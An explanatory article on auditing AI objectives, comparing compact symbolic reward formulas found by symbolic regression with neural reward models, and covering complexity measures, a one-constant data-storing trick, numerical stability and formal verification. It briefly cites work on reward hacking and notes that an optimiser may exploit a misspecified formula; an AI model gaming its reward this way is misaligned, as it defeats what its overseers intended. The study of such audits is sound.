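# Are compact symbolic objectives easier to audit than neural ones?

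## What it means to audit an objective, and how short formulas are found

An objective is the function that developers train or select an AI system to maximise. For a chess program, it might be one point for a win. For a chatbot, it is often the output of a second neural network that scores the chatbot's replies. The objective strongly affects what the system does, sometimes in ways its developers did not foresee, so people outside the team have reason to check it. Some researchers propose writing or learning objectives as short formulas because, they argue, people can check a formula but not a neural network. Scientists have worked on a related problem since the 1970s, building programs that search measured data for equations, and they know a good deal about how those equations go wrong.

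### Rewards, values and learned scores

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) write the quantity to maximise as the expected sum of the rewards $r(s_t)$ over a fixed number of steps.

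A value function gives that expected total for each starting state, under a given policy. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for reaching the door. If it starts three steps from the door, a policy that walks straight there has a value of 7, while one that wanders for twelve extra steps has a value of −5. The reward formula is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to determine the value. A compact symbolic objective is a reward or value function written as a short expression or program over named quantities.

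A neural reward model is a neural network that scores a response or an action, usually after training on human preferences. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one, and the researchers fitted a reward function to the choices. For chatbots, developers commonly start from a language model and attach a small linear layer that outputs one number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss that training reduces is

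$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the network scores the preferred reply 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, the implied probability of the human's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training shifts the weights to reverse the order. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. The preferences therefore determine only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt, and an auditor can learn very little from a single score.

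Many current systems train on rewards that are not neural. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes trained reward models from rule-based rewards and from language models prompted to act as judges. A typical rule-based reward in that paper adds a term for a correct answer to a term for the right format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, recommends such rewards wherever a program can check the task, because with a known computation "you can reason about what the model is being pushed toward". Programs can check mathematics and code, but not most of what people ask a chatbot for.

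### Five questions for an auditor

In an audit, someone other than the builder checks what an objective rewards, whether the builder intended that, and what it will lead to. The auditor has to answer five questions.

1. What does the objective score highly?
2. Is that what its builders intended?
3. Would refitting on new data give the same objective?
4. How does it behave outside the data?
5. What behaviour will it produce when a system optimises it?

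A short formula helps a reader see what scores highly, but judging whether that is what the designers intended takes knowledge that no formula contains. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A reader could find the sign of the asthma term in a readable model, but would need to know about hospital practice to see why using the model to decide who gets treated would be dangerous.

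Refitting takes more data, or at least a second pass over resampled data. Optimisation is harder still to audit, because the audit must then cover what someone or something else will do with the formula. Lipton gives the example of credit scores. The American scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can still improve their debt ratio by requesting larger credit lines while spending the same amount, which raises their score without changing their ability to repay.

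### Finding a formula in data

Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical expression that fits the data. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) defines it as treating both the equation's structure and its constants as unknown, whereas ordinary regression fixes the structure and fits only the constants. Makke and Chawla's review, *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2023), traces the approach back to BACON, a program from the late 1970s that rediscovered Coulomb's law of electric force and other laws.

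To illustrate the steps, suppose raters score written explanations, and $x$ is the number of worked examples in each. The average ratings $y$ below come from the rule $y = 2x - 0.5x^2$, with errors of up to 0.1 added.

| Worked examples, $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, $y$ | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −0.1 |

The user first chooses a set of operators, such as addition, subtraction and multiplication, along with the variable $x$ and free constants. Every expression built from these is a tree. The root of the tree for $x(a - bx)$ is a multiplication, whose branches are $x$ and a subtraction. The subtraction's branches are $a$ and the product of $b$ and $x$. This tree has seven nodes, and the number of nodes is a common measure of a formula's length.

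The classic search method, genetic programming, starts with a population of random trees, measures how well each fits, keeps the better ones and makes new ones from them by swapping branches between two trees or replacing a branch with a random one. Each tree shape also needs its constants fitted. For $x(a - bx)$, least squares gives $a = 2.04$ and $b = 0.51$. Fitting constants is trivial with one variable and five points, but not in general. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) lists it among the field's long-standing difficulties, along with the tendency of formulas to grow more complex than they need to be.

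The search ends with a set of candidates, some short and some accurate.

| Formula | Nodes | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00$ | 1 | 3.64 |
| $1.06 - 0.03x$ | 5 | 3.63 |
| $x(2.04 - 0.51x)$ | 7 | 0.033 |
| cubic with four constants | 13 | 0.014 |
| quartic with five constants | 17 | 0 |

Plotted as error against length, these points form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, along which a lower error requires a longer formula. The error drops sharply at seven nodes and changes little afterwards. Users usually pick the formula at this bend, called the "elbow". Here it is the right choice, because the quartic passes through all five ratings and so fits their mistakes too.

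Adding the sine function to the operator set allows the formula $2.08\sin(0.79x)$, which has six nodes and an error of 0.022. It is both shorter and more accurate than the parabola, the formula with the correct structure, so the parabola is no longer on the curve. The two formulas are hard to tell apart between zero and four examples, but at ten examples the parabola gives a score of about −31 and the sine gives 2.08, the same as for two examples. Both formulas are easy to read, yet a system trained to maximise the sine would gain no score by choosing explanations with two examples over explanations with ten.

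The other main method drops the open-ended search. In SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, fix a library of candidate terms in advance and look for a weighted sum in which most of the weights are zero. They designed it for systems that change over time, so the quantity to explain is normally a rate of change, but the same regression runs on the ratings. Take the library $1, x, x^2, x^3$. Ordinary least squares gives every term a weight:

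$$y = 0.09 + 1.71x - 0.31x^2 - 0.03x^3.$$

The user sets a threshold, here 0.1, and the algorithm deletes every term whose weight is smaller than that in absolute value. This removes the constant and the cubic term. The algorithm then refits the remaining terms, which gives $2.04x - 0.51x^2$, and repeats both steps until no more terms drop out. Here it stops after one refit because both remaining weights are above the threshold. A higher threshold gives a formula with fewer terms, and Brunton and colleagues suggest choosing it with held-out data and the elbow of the same kind of trade-off curve.

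The method is fast and simple, and its results depend on two choices by the user. The first is the scale of the inputs. If the raters had counted worked examples in tens, the weight on the cubic term would have been about −33, and the same threshold would have kept the term. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) therefore advises normalising the library's columns when their magnitudes differ a lot. The second choice is the library itself. SINDy can return only terms that the user put in it, and *SINDy-KANs* (2026) points out that a system with nested functions may need a library that is very large or difficult to guess.

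### Where the formula sits

A "readable objective" in an AI system can refer to any of three arrangements. An auditor has to know which one, because reading the same formula gives different information in each.

In the simplest arrangement, the formula is the objective in use. In GRACE, a method by Sapora and colleagues, a language model writes reward functions as Python code from expert demonstrations, and an evolutionary search improves them. The agent then trains on this code, so an auditor can read the objective directly. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) and its successor, *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), similarly use trees of local rules, learned from human preferences, as reward functions.

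A surrogate formula, by contrast, imitates a neural model that remains in use. Its value depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against relying on surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She observes that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original unnecessary, and that one with 90% fidelity is wrong about the original 10% of the time. Even a surrogate that matches the original's predictions can use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age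 and criminal history.

In the remaining arrangement a formula combines scores that neural networks produce. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, compute a reward as

$$r(x,y) = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_{10}c_{10},$$

where the $c$'s are scores for ten concepts such as helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity. They present this as a step towards "auditable" reward models, and the sum is certainly easy to follow. But a network predicts each concept score from the text, after training on labels that came from another language model, and a further learned function sets the weights afresh for every prompt. A reader can see that a reply did well because it scored high on helpfulness and helpfulness weighed heavily. What the network responds to under the name "helpfulness" is a separate matter, and the formula has nothing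 on it.

Real systems can fall between these arrangements. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distils a neural policy for dividing radio capacity among classes of mobile traffic into one closed-form expression per class, which it calls symbolic policy auditing. The expressions are easy to read. For example, ordinary mobile broadband's claim on capacity rises with its own demand and falls as competing traffic grows. However, they are formulas for a policy, not an objective. They also take four learned concepts as inputs, and connecting those concepts to the raw network measurements requires a separate attribution analysis. The expressions are surrogates only if the operator still runs the original network.

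### The claim under test

Rudin makes the most general argument for readable models. Inherently interpretable models, she writes, "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes", so there is no separate explanation that might misdescribe the model. She also denies that readable models are normally less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results let her team repair the data and improve its predictions by more than that. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input.

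This is good evidence for the setting Rudin describes, which is structured data with naturally meaningful features. She adds that sparsity helps in some domains and not in others. The text of a chatbot's reply is not that kind of data. Her examples are also predictors that inform a decision, and no learning system was searching for inputs that would raise their outputs.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that neural networks are good at learning because gradients show how to improve each weight a little at a time, whereas a search through all possible programs is hopelessly large. This advantage doesn't extend beyond training. They write, "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." They want developers to let a network discover the algorithm, then use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to convert it into ordinary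 code. Developers would run only code that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Because the assurance comes from the proof rather than from people reading the code, the code need not be short. Humans would still write the specification, with AI assistance, and the proof would not establish that the specification matches what people intended.

Sapora and colleagues, who learn symbolic rewards, describe their reward functions as code "that can be inspected and verified". They also say that a reward is often far simpler to express than the policy that maximises it, which is a reason to expect short reward functions to exist. For example, "reach the door" is a short instruction even where the policy for walking there needs a large network. The 2021 work on reward trees calls neural reward functions "notoriously opaque to scrutiny". Specialists in neural reward models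 do not really dispute this. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining the internals of such models, describes them as the "least mechanistically understood component of the alignment pipeline".

Lipton distinguishes between simulatable and decomposable models, and "inspected" can refer to either property. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model with ten thousand well-named features may be decomposable but far too large to simulate. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a big enough linear model or decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even in a decomposable model, the intuitive explanation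 of a weight can mislead. For example, the weight relating vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy, and both versions look equally intuitive.

Short formulas mainly improve simulatability, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also describes as the aim of symbolic regression. The two properties need different tests. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed people on both, asking them to pick out a formula's output in some questions and to say how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval in others.

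A formula can have the first property without the second. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues, 2020) used symbolic regression to find rewards for simple games and simulated robots, and recommended symbolic rewards as better suited to formal verification and to removing bias. Its main example is a reward for PixelCopter, a game in which a helicopter has to avoid obstacles. The reward uses 22 operations, while the neural alternative has 5,634 parameters. Anyone with a calculator and the list of operators can work through it. But one step takes the tangent of the cosine of the distance to the next obstacle, which has no obvious connection to flying a helicopter, and Sheikh and colleagues write that they "cannot claim" the rewards they discovered are interpretable.

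## What the length of a formula measures and what it hides

Comparing the number of operations in a formula with the number of parameters in a network, as in the PixelCopter example, is rough, and even the formula's length can be counted in several ways. The choice of measure affects which formulas a search finds. It also affects the case for auditing, since shortness is the main reason to expect that people can check a formula.

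### Counting symbols

PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, measures a formula's complexity by its node count by default. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) presents node count alongside two measures that depend on nesting. Depth is the number of steps from the root of the tree to its furthest leaf, and expression complexity is the sum of the sizes of all the subtrees. For example, $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ has seven nodes, and so does a chain of six functions applied to $x$, such as $\sin(\exp(\cos(\dots)))$, but the chain has a depth of 6 rather than 2 and an expression complexity of 28 rather than 17.

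Two programs can disagree even about the number of nodes. *SymbolNet* (2024) gives a length of 17 for

$$c_1\tanh(c_2x_2^2) + c_3x_2x_4\sin(c_4x_3),$$

using a software library in which one multiplication can take any number of factors. If each multiplication takes only two, the same formula has 19 nodes. Both counts also treat a tanh as equal to a plus sign. *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) proposes giving different functions different weights instead. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, reply that such weights still have no basis in how people analyse a formula. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, calls the usual definitions of complexity "largely arbitrary" and points out that changing the definition changes which formulas lie on the trade-off curve.

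The set of allowed operators makes a bigger difference. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A reward might use it to make a score increase with some quantity and then level off. If the operator set includes tanh, then $\tanh(x)$ has two nodes. If it has only exponentials and arithmetic, the same function becomes

$$1 - \frac{2}{e^{2x}+1},$$

which has ten. With arithmetic alone, no formula of any length is equal to it, because a ratio of polynomials that levels off in both directions must level off at the same value in both.

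At the other extreme, *All elementary functions from a single operator* (Odrzywołek, 2026) showed that the operator $\mathrm{eml}(x,y) = e^x - \ln y$, together with the number 1, can produce every function on a scientific calculator, including tanh. A reader has only one operator to learn, but the formulas are long. $e^x$ becomes $\mathrm{eml}(x,1)$, which has three nodes, and the natural logarithm takes seven. π, a single key on most calculators, has a length of 193 according to *Evaluating the Exp-Minus-Log Sheffer Operator for Battery Characterization* (2026).

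Description length, the length of the coded message needed to send a formula to someone else, takes some account of the operators. Under Desmond's rule, a formula with $k$ nodes, drawn from $n$ distinct symbols, takes $k \ln n$ nats, plus the nats needed for its constants. If all constants count as one symbol, $\tanh(x)$ takes $2 \ln 2 = 1.4$ nats and the version with exponentials takes $10 \ln 7 = 19.5$, before counting the values of constants. So the result still depends on the operator set, as Desmond notes for $\tan(x)$ and $\sin(x)/\cos(x)$. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) adds in a footnote that the sender would also have to communicate the set in advance, which takes information too. A builder can shorten any formula by naming a complicated piece of it, but the auditor then has to read the definition of the new name.

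Length can also overstate how difficult something is to understand. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar looked at the temperature of ice as it absorbs heat and turns to water and then steam. The temperature rises, stays level while the ice melts, rises again, stays level while the water boils, and rises once more. Anyone can draw this curve, but it is hard to write with standard functions. PySR, allowed up to 40 nodes, produced nested cosines, exponentials and logarithms with an $R^2$ of 0.867, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar then allowed formulas to include curves that the reader sees as plots. This gave

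$$t = s_1\!\left(\frac{E}{m} + s_2(t_0)\right),$$

where $E$ is the energy supplied, $m$ the mass, $t_0$ the starting temperature, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are plotted curves. The $R^2$ was 0.999. From the slope of one plot they read off the heat capacity of water as 1.01 calories per gram per degree, where the true value is 1.00.

### One constant can hold a whole dataset

A node count gives 2 and 2.0417396 the same length. AIC and BIC, two standard statistical criteria, penalise only the number of constants. In *One parameter is always enough* (2018), Steven Piantadosi took advantage of this with an equation that can fit any scatter plot by adjusting a single constant. Boué (2019) explains the construction in *Real numbers, data science and chaos* and applies it to sound and images.

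The trick works on the five ratings of written explanations from the earlier example: 0.1, 1.4, 2.1, 1.5 and −0.1. Adding 0.1 to each and dividing by 10 gives 0.02, 0.15, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.00. Writing their decimals one after another makes a single constant, $\alpha = 0.0215221600$. Multiplying $\alpha$ by 100 moves the digits two places to the left, giving 2.15221600. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.152216, which starts with the second rating. The full formula is

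$$y = 10\,\mathrm{frac}(100^x\alpha) - 0.1,$$

where frac keeps only the part of a number after the decimal point.

This formula reproduces all five ratings to within 0.03. Its sum of squared errors is 0.001, compared with 0.014 for the cubic, and it has ten nodes to the cubic's thirteen. A search that allowed frac would therefore replace the cubic with this formula on the trade-off curve. But the formula only stores the five ratings as digits. The digits run out after four worked examples, so it gives −0.1 for any larger number.

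Boué does the same thing in binary, with a smooth function in place of frac:

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of binary digits stored for each data point. The factor $2^{x\tau}$ shifts the digits by $\tau$ places each time $x$ goes up by one. The squared sine repeats at regular intervals, so whole cycles don't change its value, and the leading digits drop out just as they do with frac. Each value must be put through the inverse of the squared sine before its digits are stored in the constant, so that the formula returns the original value. With the right choice of $\alpha$, Boué's formula can reproduce drawings of animals, a voice saying "Hello world" and small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each.

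The constant needs many digits. Fifty data points at 8 bits each need 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, and a thousand points need about 2,400. An ordinary computer number holds about 16 digits, so Boué had to use software that handles longer numbers. In one test he stored 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, in a constant of about 230 digits. The formula matched those 95 days and gave random values afterwards.

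Description length deals with this by including the bits needed to write the constants. For $y(2x+7)$, *Probabilistic Regular Tree Priors for Scientific Symbolic Reasoning* (2023) counts five symbols drawn from a set of four (×, +, $x$ and $y$), at 2 bits each, and then adds the bits for the 2 and the 7 separately. Counted this way, Boué's fifty points take up 400 bits inside the constant, the same as listing them at the same precision, so the formula hasn't compressed anything. Researchers also use description length to choose between candidate formulas.

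An auditor can run a rougher check by rounding the constants. The parabola $x(2.04 - 0.51x)$ gives nearly the same ratings when its constants are rounded to 2 and 0.5. But rounding $\alpha$ to 0.02152 lowers the rating for three worked examples from 1.5 to −0.1.

Ordinary constants can also hide what a formula represents. On one benchmark, Desmond's method found the seven-node formula $0.3989 \times 0.6065^{x^2}$. This is the standard normal bell curve, since 0.3989 is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and 0.6065 is about $1/\sqrt{e}$. The textbook version, $e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, is longer, but many more readers would recognise it.

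### Formulas that magnify rounding errors

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also use rounding to assess formulas in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their Effective Information Criterion (EIC) measures a formula's structural stability by calculating how much the formula amplifies rounding errors during its computation. They observe that scientists verified many basic laws of physics with slide rules, which give three or four significant digits, so a formula that works only at high precision is unlikely to be such a law.

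Suppose each step of the calculation rounds its result and so adds a small random error, proportional to the result, with variance $\sigma^2$. Errors from earlier steps pass through later ones, which can enlarge or shrink them. Let $s_k^2$ be the variance of the accumulated relative error at node $k$, divided by $\sigma^2$. Then, for very small errors,

$$s_k^2 = 1 + \sum_i \kappa_{k,i}^2\, s_i^2, \qquad \kappa_{k,i} = \frac{y_i}{y_k}\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial y_i}.$$

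The sum runs over the node's inputs $y_i$, and $y_k$ is its output. The 1 represents the node's own rounding error. The condition number $\kappa_{k,i}$ is roughly the percentage change in the output when input $i$ changes by 1%. Variables and constants have $s^2 = 1$. To get the EIC, Yu and colleagues average $s_k^2$ over the data at each node, take the square root and then the base-10 logarithm, and keep the largest result. The EIC is approximately the number of significant digits lost at the worst point in the calculation.

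Their example is $10000x - 9999x$, which equals $x$. In a multiplication, a 1% change in either factor changes the product by 1%, so both condition numbers are 1 and each product has $s^2 = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. The subtraction takes in $10000x$ and $9999x$ and returns only $x$, so its condition numbers are 10,000 and −9,999. At the root,

$$s^2 = 1 + 3(10000^2 + 9999^2) \approx 6.0 \times 10^8.$$

The square root is about 24,500, and its logarithm is 4.39, so the formula loses about 4.4 digits. On a calculator that keeps four digits, with $x = 1.234$, both products round to 12,340 and the calculator gives 0.

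The EIC uses the value at the worst node because later steps can mask its instability. In $\ln(e^x)$ with $x = 100$, the exponential multiplies the rounding error by about 100, but the logarithm reduces that factor to about 1.4 at the root. The EIC of $\ln(e^x)$ is therefore 2, while the EIC of the equivalent formula $x$ is 0.

The EIC therefore scores how a function is written rather than the function itself. An auditor who first simplified both examples to $x$ would find no problem. Losing four digits also matters little when a computer carries sixteen. The criterion is more useful to an auditor as a warning about structure, because someone who reads only the first term of $10000x - 9999x$ would think that $x$ has ten thousand times its actual effect.

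Neither length nor depth picks up this kind of problem. Yu and colleagues compare two formulas that both have 20 symbols and a depth of 8, with $R^2$ values of 0.984 and 0.980 on test data. The less accurate one is a sum of simple terms:

$$9.3 + 0.37e^{0.98x} + 0.63x - x^2 + 5\cos x.$$

The other starts with a straight line but also puts the cotangent of $-290x$ inside two nested sines. That cotangent goes through its whole range every time $x$ changes by 0.011, so a reader is unlikely to be able to tell what the formula does between data points.

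Yu and colleagues measured how common such formulas are by running 17 symbolic regression algorithms on 133 known equations, 119 from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and 14 from a collection of differential equations. The known equations had an average EIC of 0.85. The table shows results for six of the algorithms on data without added noise.

| Algorithm | Average length | Runs with $R^2$ above 0.99 | Average EIC |
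|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 9 | 68% | 2.1 |
| DSR | 15 | 34% | 1.3 |
| SNIP | 25 | 15% | 2.7 |
| Operon | 69 | 94% | 3.2 |
| AI Feynman 2 | 113 | 85% | 1.2 |
| SBP-GP | 513 | 94% | 7.9 |

The shortest formulas were not the most stable. PySR's were about a twelfth as long as AI Feynman 2's but lost nearly one digit more. Yu and colleagues attribute AI Feynman 2's stability to its strategy of looking for symmetries and splitting a problem into parts. DSR gets stable formulas by banning certain structures, such as nested trigonometric functions, and often fails to fit the data as a result. Formulas written with the help of language models for a separate 2025 benchmark lost an average of 2.8 digits, which is a reason to run the same check on rewards that a language model writes.

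Yu and colleagues also tested whether people prefer stable formulas. They recruited 108 volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and showed each of them ten pairs of formulas, along with a plot of the data and each formula's accuracy and length. The volunteers picked the formula they found more interpretable in each pair, without seeing the EIC. After removing answers given in under a minute, the researchers had 870 ratings according to the main text, or 840 according to an appendix. The volunteers chose the stabler formula 69.8% of the time. Agreement between volunteers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.37, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

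The test favoured the EIC. All the formulas had one or two variables. The two formulas in each pair differed by at most 2 symbols in length and 0.02 in $R^2$, but by at least 2 in EIC, and the selection procedure favoured the largest gaps. Even so, the volunteers picked the less stable formula in three ratings out of ten. Formulas with a high EIC often contain strange nesting, as in the cotangent example, so the volunteers may have been reacting to how the nesting looked. They also never had to use a formula to predict anything or find a mistake, so the result shows which formulas they preferred, not whether stability helps people audit.

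### What a computer can check

Because a formula is a mathematical object, an auditor who doesn't want to rely on reading it might be able to use software to prove that a reward never exceeds some limit, or that the formula in use equals the one a regulator approved.

In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero everywhere. The class contains expressions in one variable that combine rational numbers, π and $\ln 2$ using addition, multiplication, exponentials, sines and absolute values. The sine is an important part of the reason. Since $\sin(\pi n)$ is zero exactly when $n$ is a whole number, expressions with sines can encode questions about whether equations have whole-number solutions, and no algorithm can answer all of those.

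Richardson proved that no program can tell in every case whether an expression $E$ is zero everywhere. Two formulas are equal if their difference is zero everywhere, so no program can always tell whether two formulas are equal. A program also can't always tell whether a formula ever falls below a limit such as zero. $-E^2$ falls below zero somewhere unless $E$ is zero everywhere, so a program that could always detect this could also tell whether any $E$ is zero everywhere.

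The theorem rules out a method that always works, but many individual formulas are easy to check. For polynomials, a program can multiply everything out and compare coefficients. In other cases, equality can be hard to see even when the formulas are short. For example, taking the reciprocal of $x$, adding 1, taking the reciprocal, subtracting 1, taking the reciprocal again and adding 1 gives $-x$. Odrzywołek had to test huge numbers of candidate formulas for equality, and direct symbolic checking was too slow. He instead replaced the variables with constants that have no known algebraic relation to each other, such as 0.577216…, and compared the numerical results. Two formulas that give different values at one point are not equal, while those that agree very probably are, and he confirmed the matches separately.

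For limits, the simplest tool is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Take the parabola $x(2.04 - 0.51x)$ for between 0 and 4 worked examples. The first factor lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2.04, so the score lies between 0 and 8.16. This is correct but far too generous, because the true maximum is 2.04. The method treats the two factors as independent, when in fact one falls as the other rises. Writing the same parabola as

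$$2.04 - 0.51(x-2)^2$$

leaves only one $x$, and interval arithmetic then gives exactly 0 to 2.04. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar explain that the ranges are exact when the parts of a formula share no variables, and otherwise can be too wide but never too narrow. They found that 86 of 100 equations from Feynman's lectures can be rearranged so that each variable appears once, if the formula may include plotted curves of a single quantity. Where no such rearrangement exists, a program can split the range into smaller pieces and get tighter limits. For the original form of the parabola, splitting at $x = 2$ halves the upper limit to 4.08.

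The same method, applied to a formula's slope, shows where the formula rises or falls. The parabola's slope is $2.04 - 1.02x$, so the score rises up to two worked examples and falls after that. Some symbolic regression programs include such checks in the search. The user sets a shape constraint, for example that a score must never fall as accuracy rises, and the program rejects any formula it can't show meets the constraint.

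Neural networks can be analyzed in the same way. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar note that a network built from sigmoid functions, which are rescaled tanh functions, is technically a very long closed-form formula. Many networks use a simpler unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Checking a limit is always possible in principle for these networks, because each unit is either on or off and the network is linear once those settings are fixed. In that respect they are easier to check than a short formula with sines. However, the number of combinations of settings can double with each unit. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that such checks are NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Their program, Reluplex, still proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs and five inputs from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions.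 Interval arithmetic is much faster, but it treats the units in a layer as independent even though they share the same inputs, so the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful.

A chatbot's reward model is hard to verify because it usually has billions of weights and because its input is text. The aircraft networks take in quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can specify the range to check. For text, no obvious range of input numbers corresponds to "the same answer, but more flattering". Such a requirement is easy to write down for a formula over named quantities. But if a neural network supplies those quantities, as in Laguna and colleagues' reward model, a proof about the formula doesn't cover that network.

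## Whether the formula found is the one that produced the data

A proof about a formula holds whether or not that formula produced the data. In the earlier example with five ratings, a parabola produced the data, but a search that allowed sines found a shorter formula that fitted better. An auditor who mistook the sine formula for the raters' rule would be wrong about what the raters want. Researchers study this problem by generating data from known formulas and checking whether a program can recover them.

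### How noise hides a formula

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked when someone who doesn't know the formula behind a dataset could identify it. They assume that a formula produced every value of $y$ and that a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, was then added. They compare candidate formulas by description length, which they approximate as

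$$H = N\ln s_y + \frac{k}{2}\ln N - \ln p(m) + C.$$

Here $N$ is the number of data points, $s_y$ is the formula's root-mean-square error, $k$ is the number of constants in it, and $C$ is the same for every formula. The term $p(m)$ is the probability given to the formula $m$ before seeing the data. It depends on how often each operation appears in a collection of existing equations, and it is highest for formulas with no operations. A better fit shortens the description, while more constants or operations lengthen it.

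The true formula is learnable from a dataset if no other formula has a shorter description. When there is a lot of noise, the main alternative is a trivial formula such as a constant, which is very easy to describe but explains none of the variation in $y$.

Suppose the true formula's output has a variance of 1, the formula has three constants, and its structure takes 10 nats more to describe than that of the trivial formula, a single constant. With 100 data points, the two additional constants add $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, for a total of 14.6. The true formula's better fit shortens the description of the data by $50\ln(1 + 1/s^2)$ nats, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If $s = 1$, the reduction is 34.7 nats, so the true formula gives the shorter total description. If $s = 2$, the reduction is only 11.2 nats, so the trivial formula does. The two descriptions are equally long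 at $s = 1.72$.

For large datasets, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues approximate this threshold as

$$s^{\times} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\langle\delta^2\rangle N}{2\Delta + (k-1)\ln N}},$$

where $\langle\delta^2\rangle$ is the variance of the true formula's output and $\Delta$ is the gap in nats between the two structures. In the example this gives 1.85 for 100 points and 3.54 for 400, so four times as much data allows nearly twice as much noise. Above the threshold, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. The threshold keeps rising as data accumulate, so in this setting a large enough dataset always reveals the formula.

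The threshold is an upper bound, because formulas other than the constant may overtake the true one at lower noise. In one experiment with 100 points, this started to happen in some datasets when the noise reached about 0.6, and it happened in nearly all of them by 2. The threshold also applies only when judging from the data alone. Someone with good independent reasons to expect the true formula would start with a smaller gap. If the gap in the example were zero, the exact threshold for 100 points would rise from 1.72 to 3.2.

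Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that a wrong formula often predicts new data almost as well as the true one, so an auditor often can't detect it from its test error. The selected formula's predictions were close to the best possible when the noise was low, because it was the true formula, and also when the noise was very high, because the noise caused nearly all the error. If the noise in the example is 5, the typical error on new data is 5.0 for the true formula and 5.1 for the constant, which ignores every input.

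Predictions were clearly worse than noise alone would explain only near the threshold, where the true formula could be learned from some datasets but not others. To notice this, an auditor would need to know the noise level, for example by having several raters score the same item. At low noise, the selected formula predicted better than a neural network, whose error stopped falling because the network had to interpolate between data points.

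### Accuracy and recovery

SRBench, which William La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, scores symbolic regression programs separately on accuracy and on recovery of known equations. A program recovers an equation if its formula differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues point out in *ERBench* (2026) that new programs could no longer be compared fairly once the test equations were public, and that SRBench's 2025 revision mainly ranks programs by predictive accuracy.

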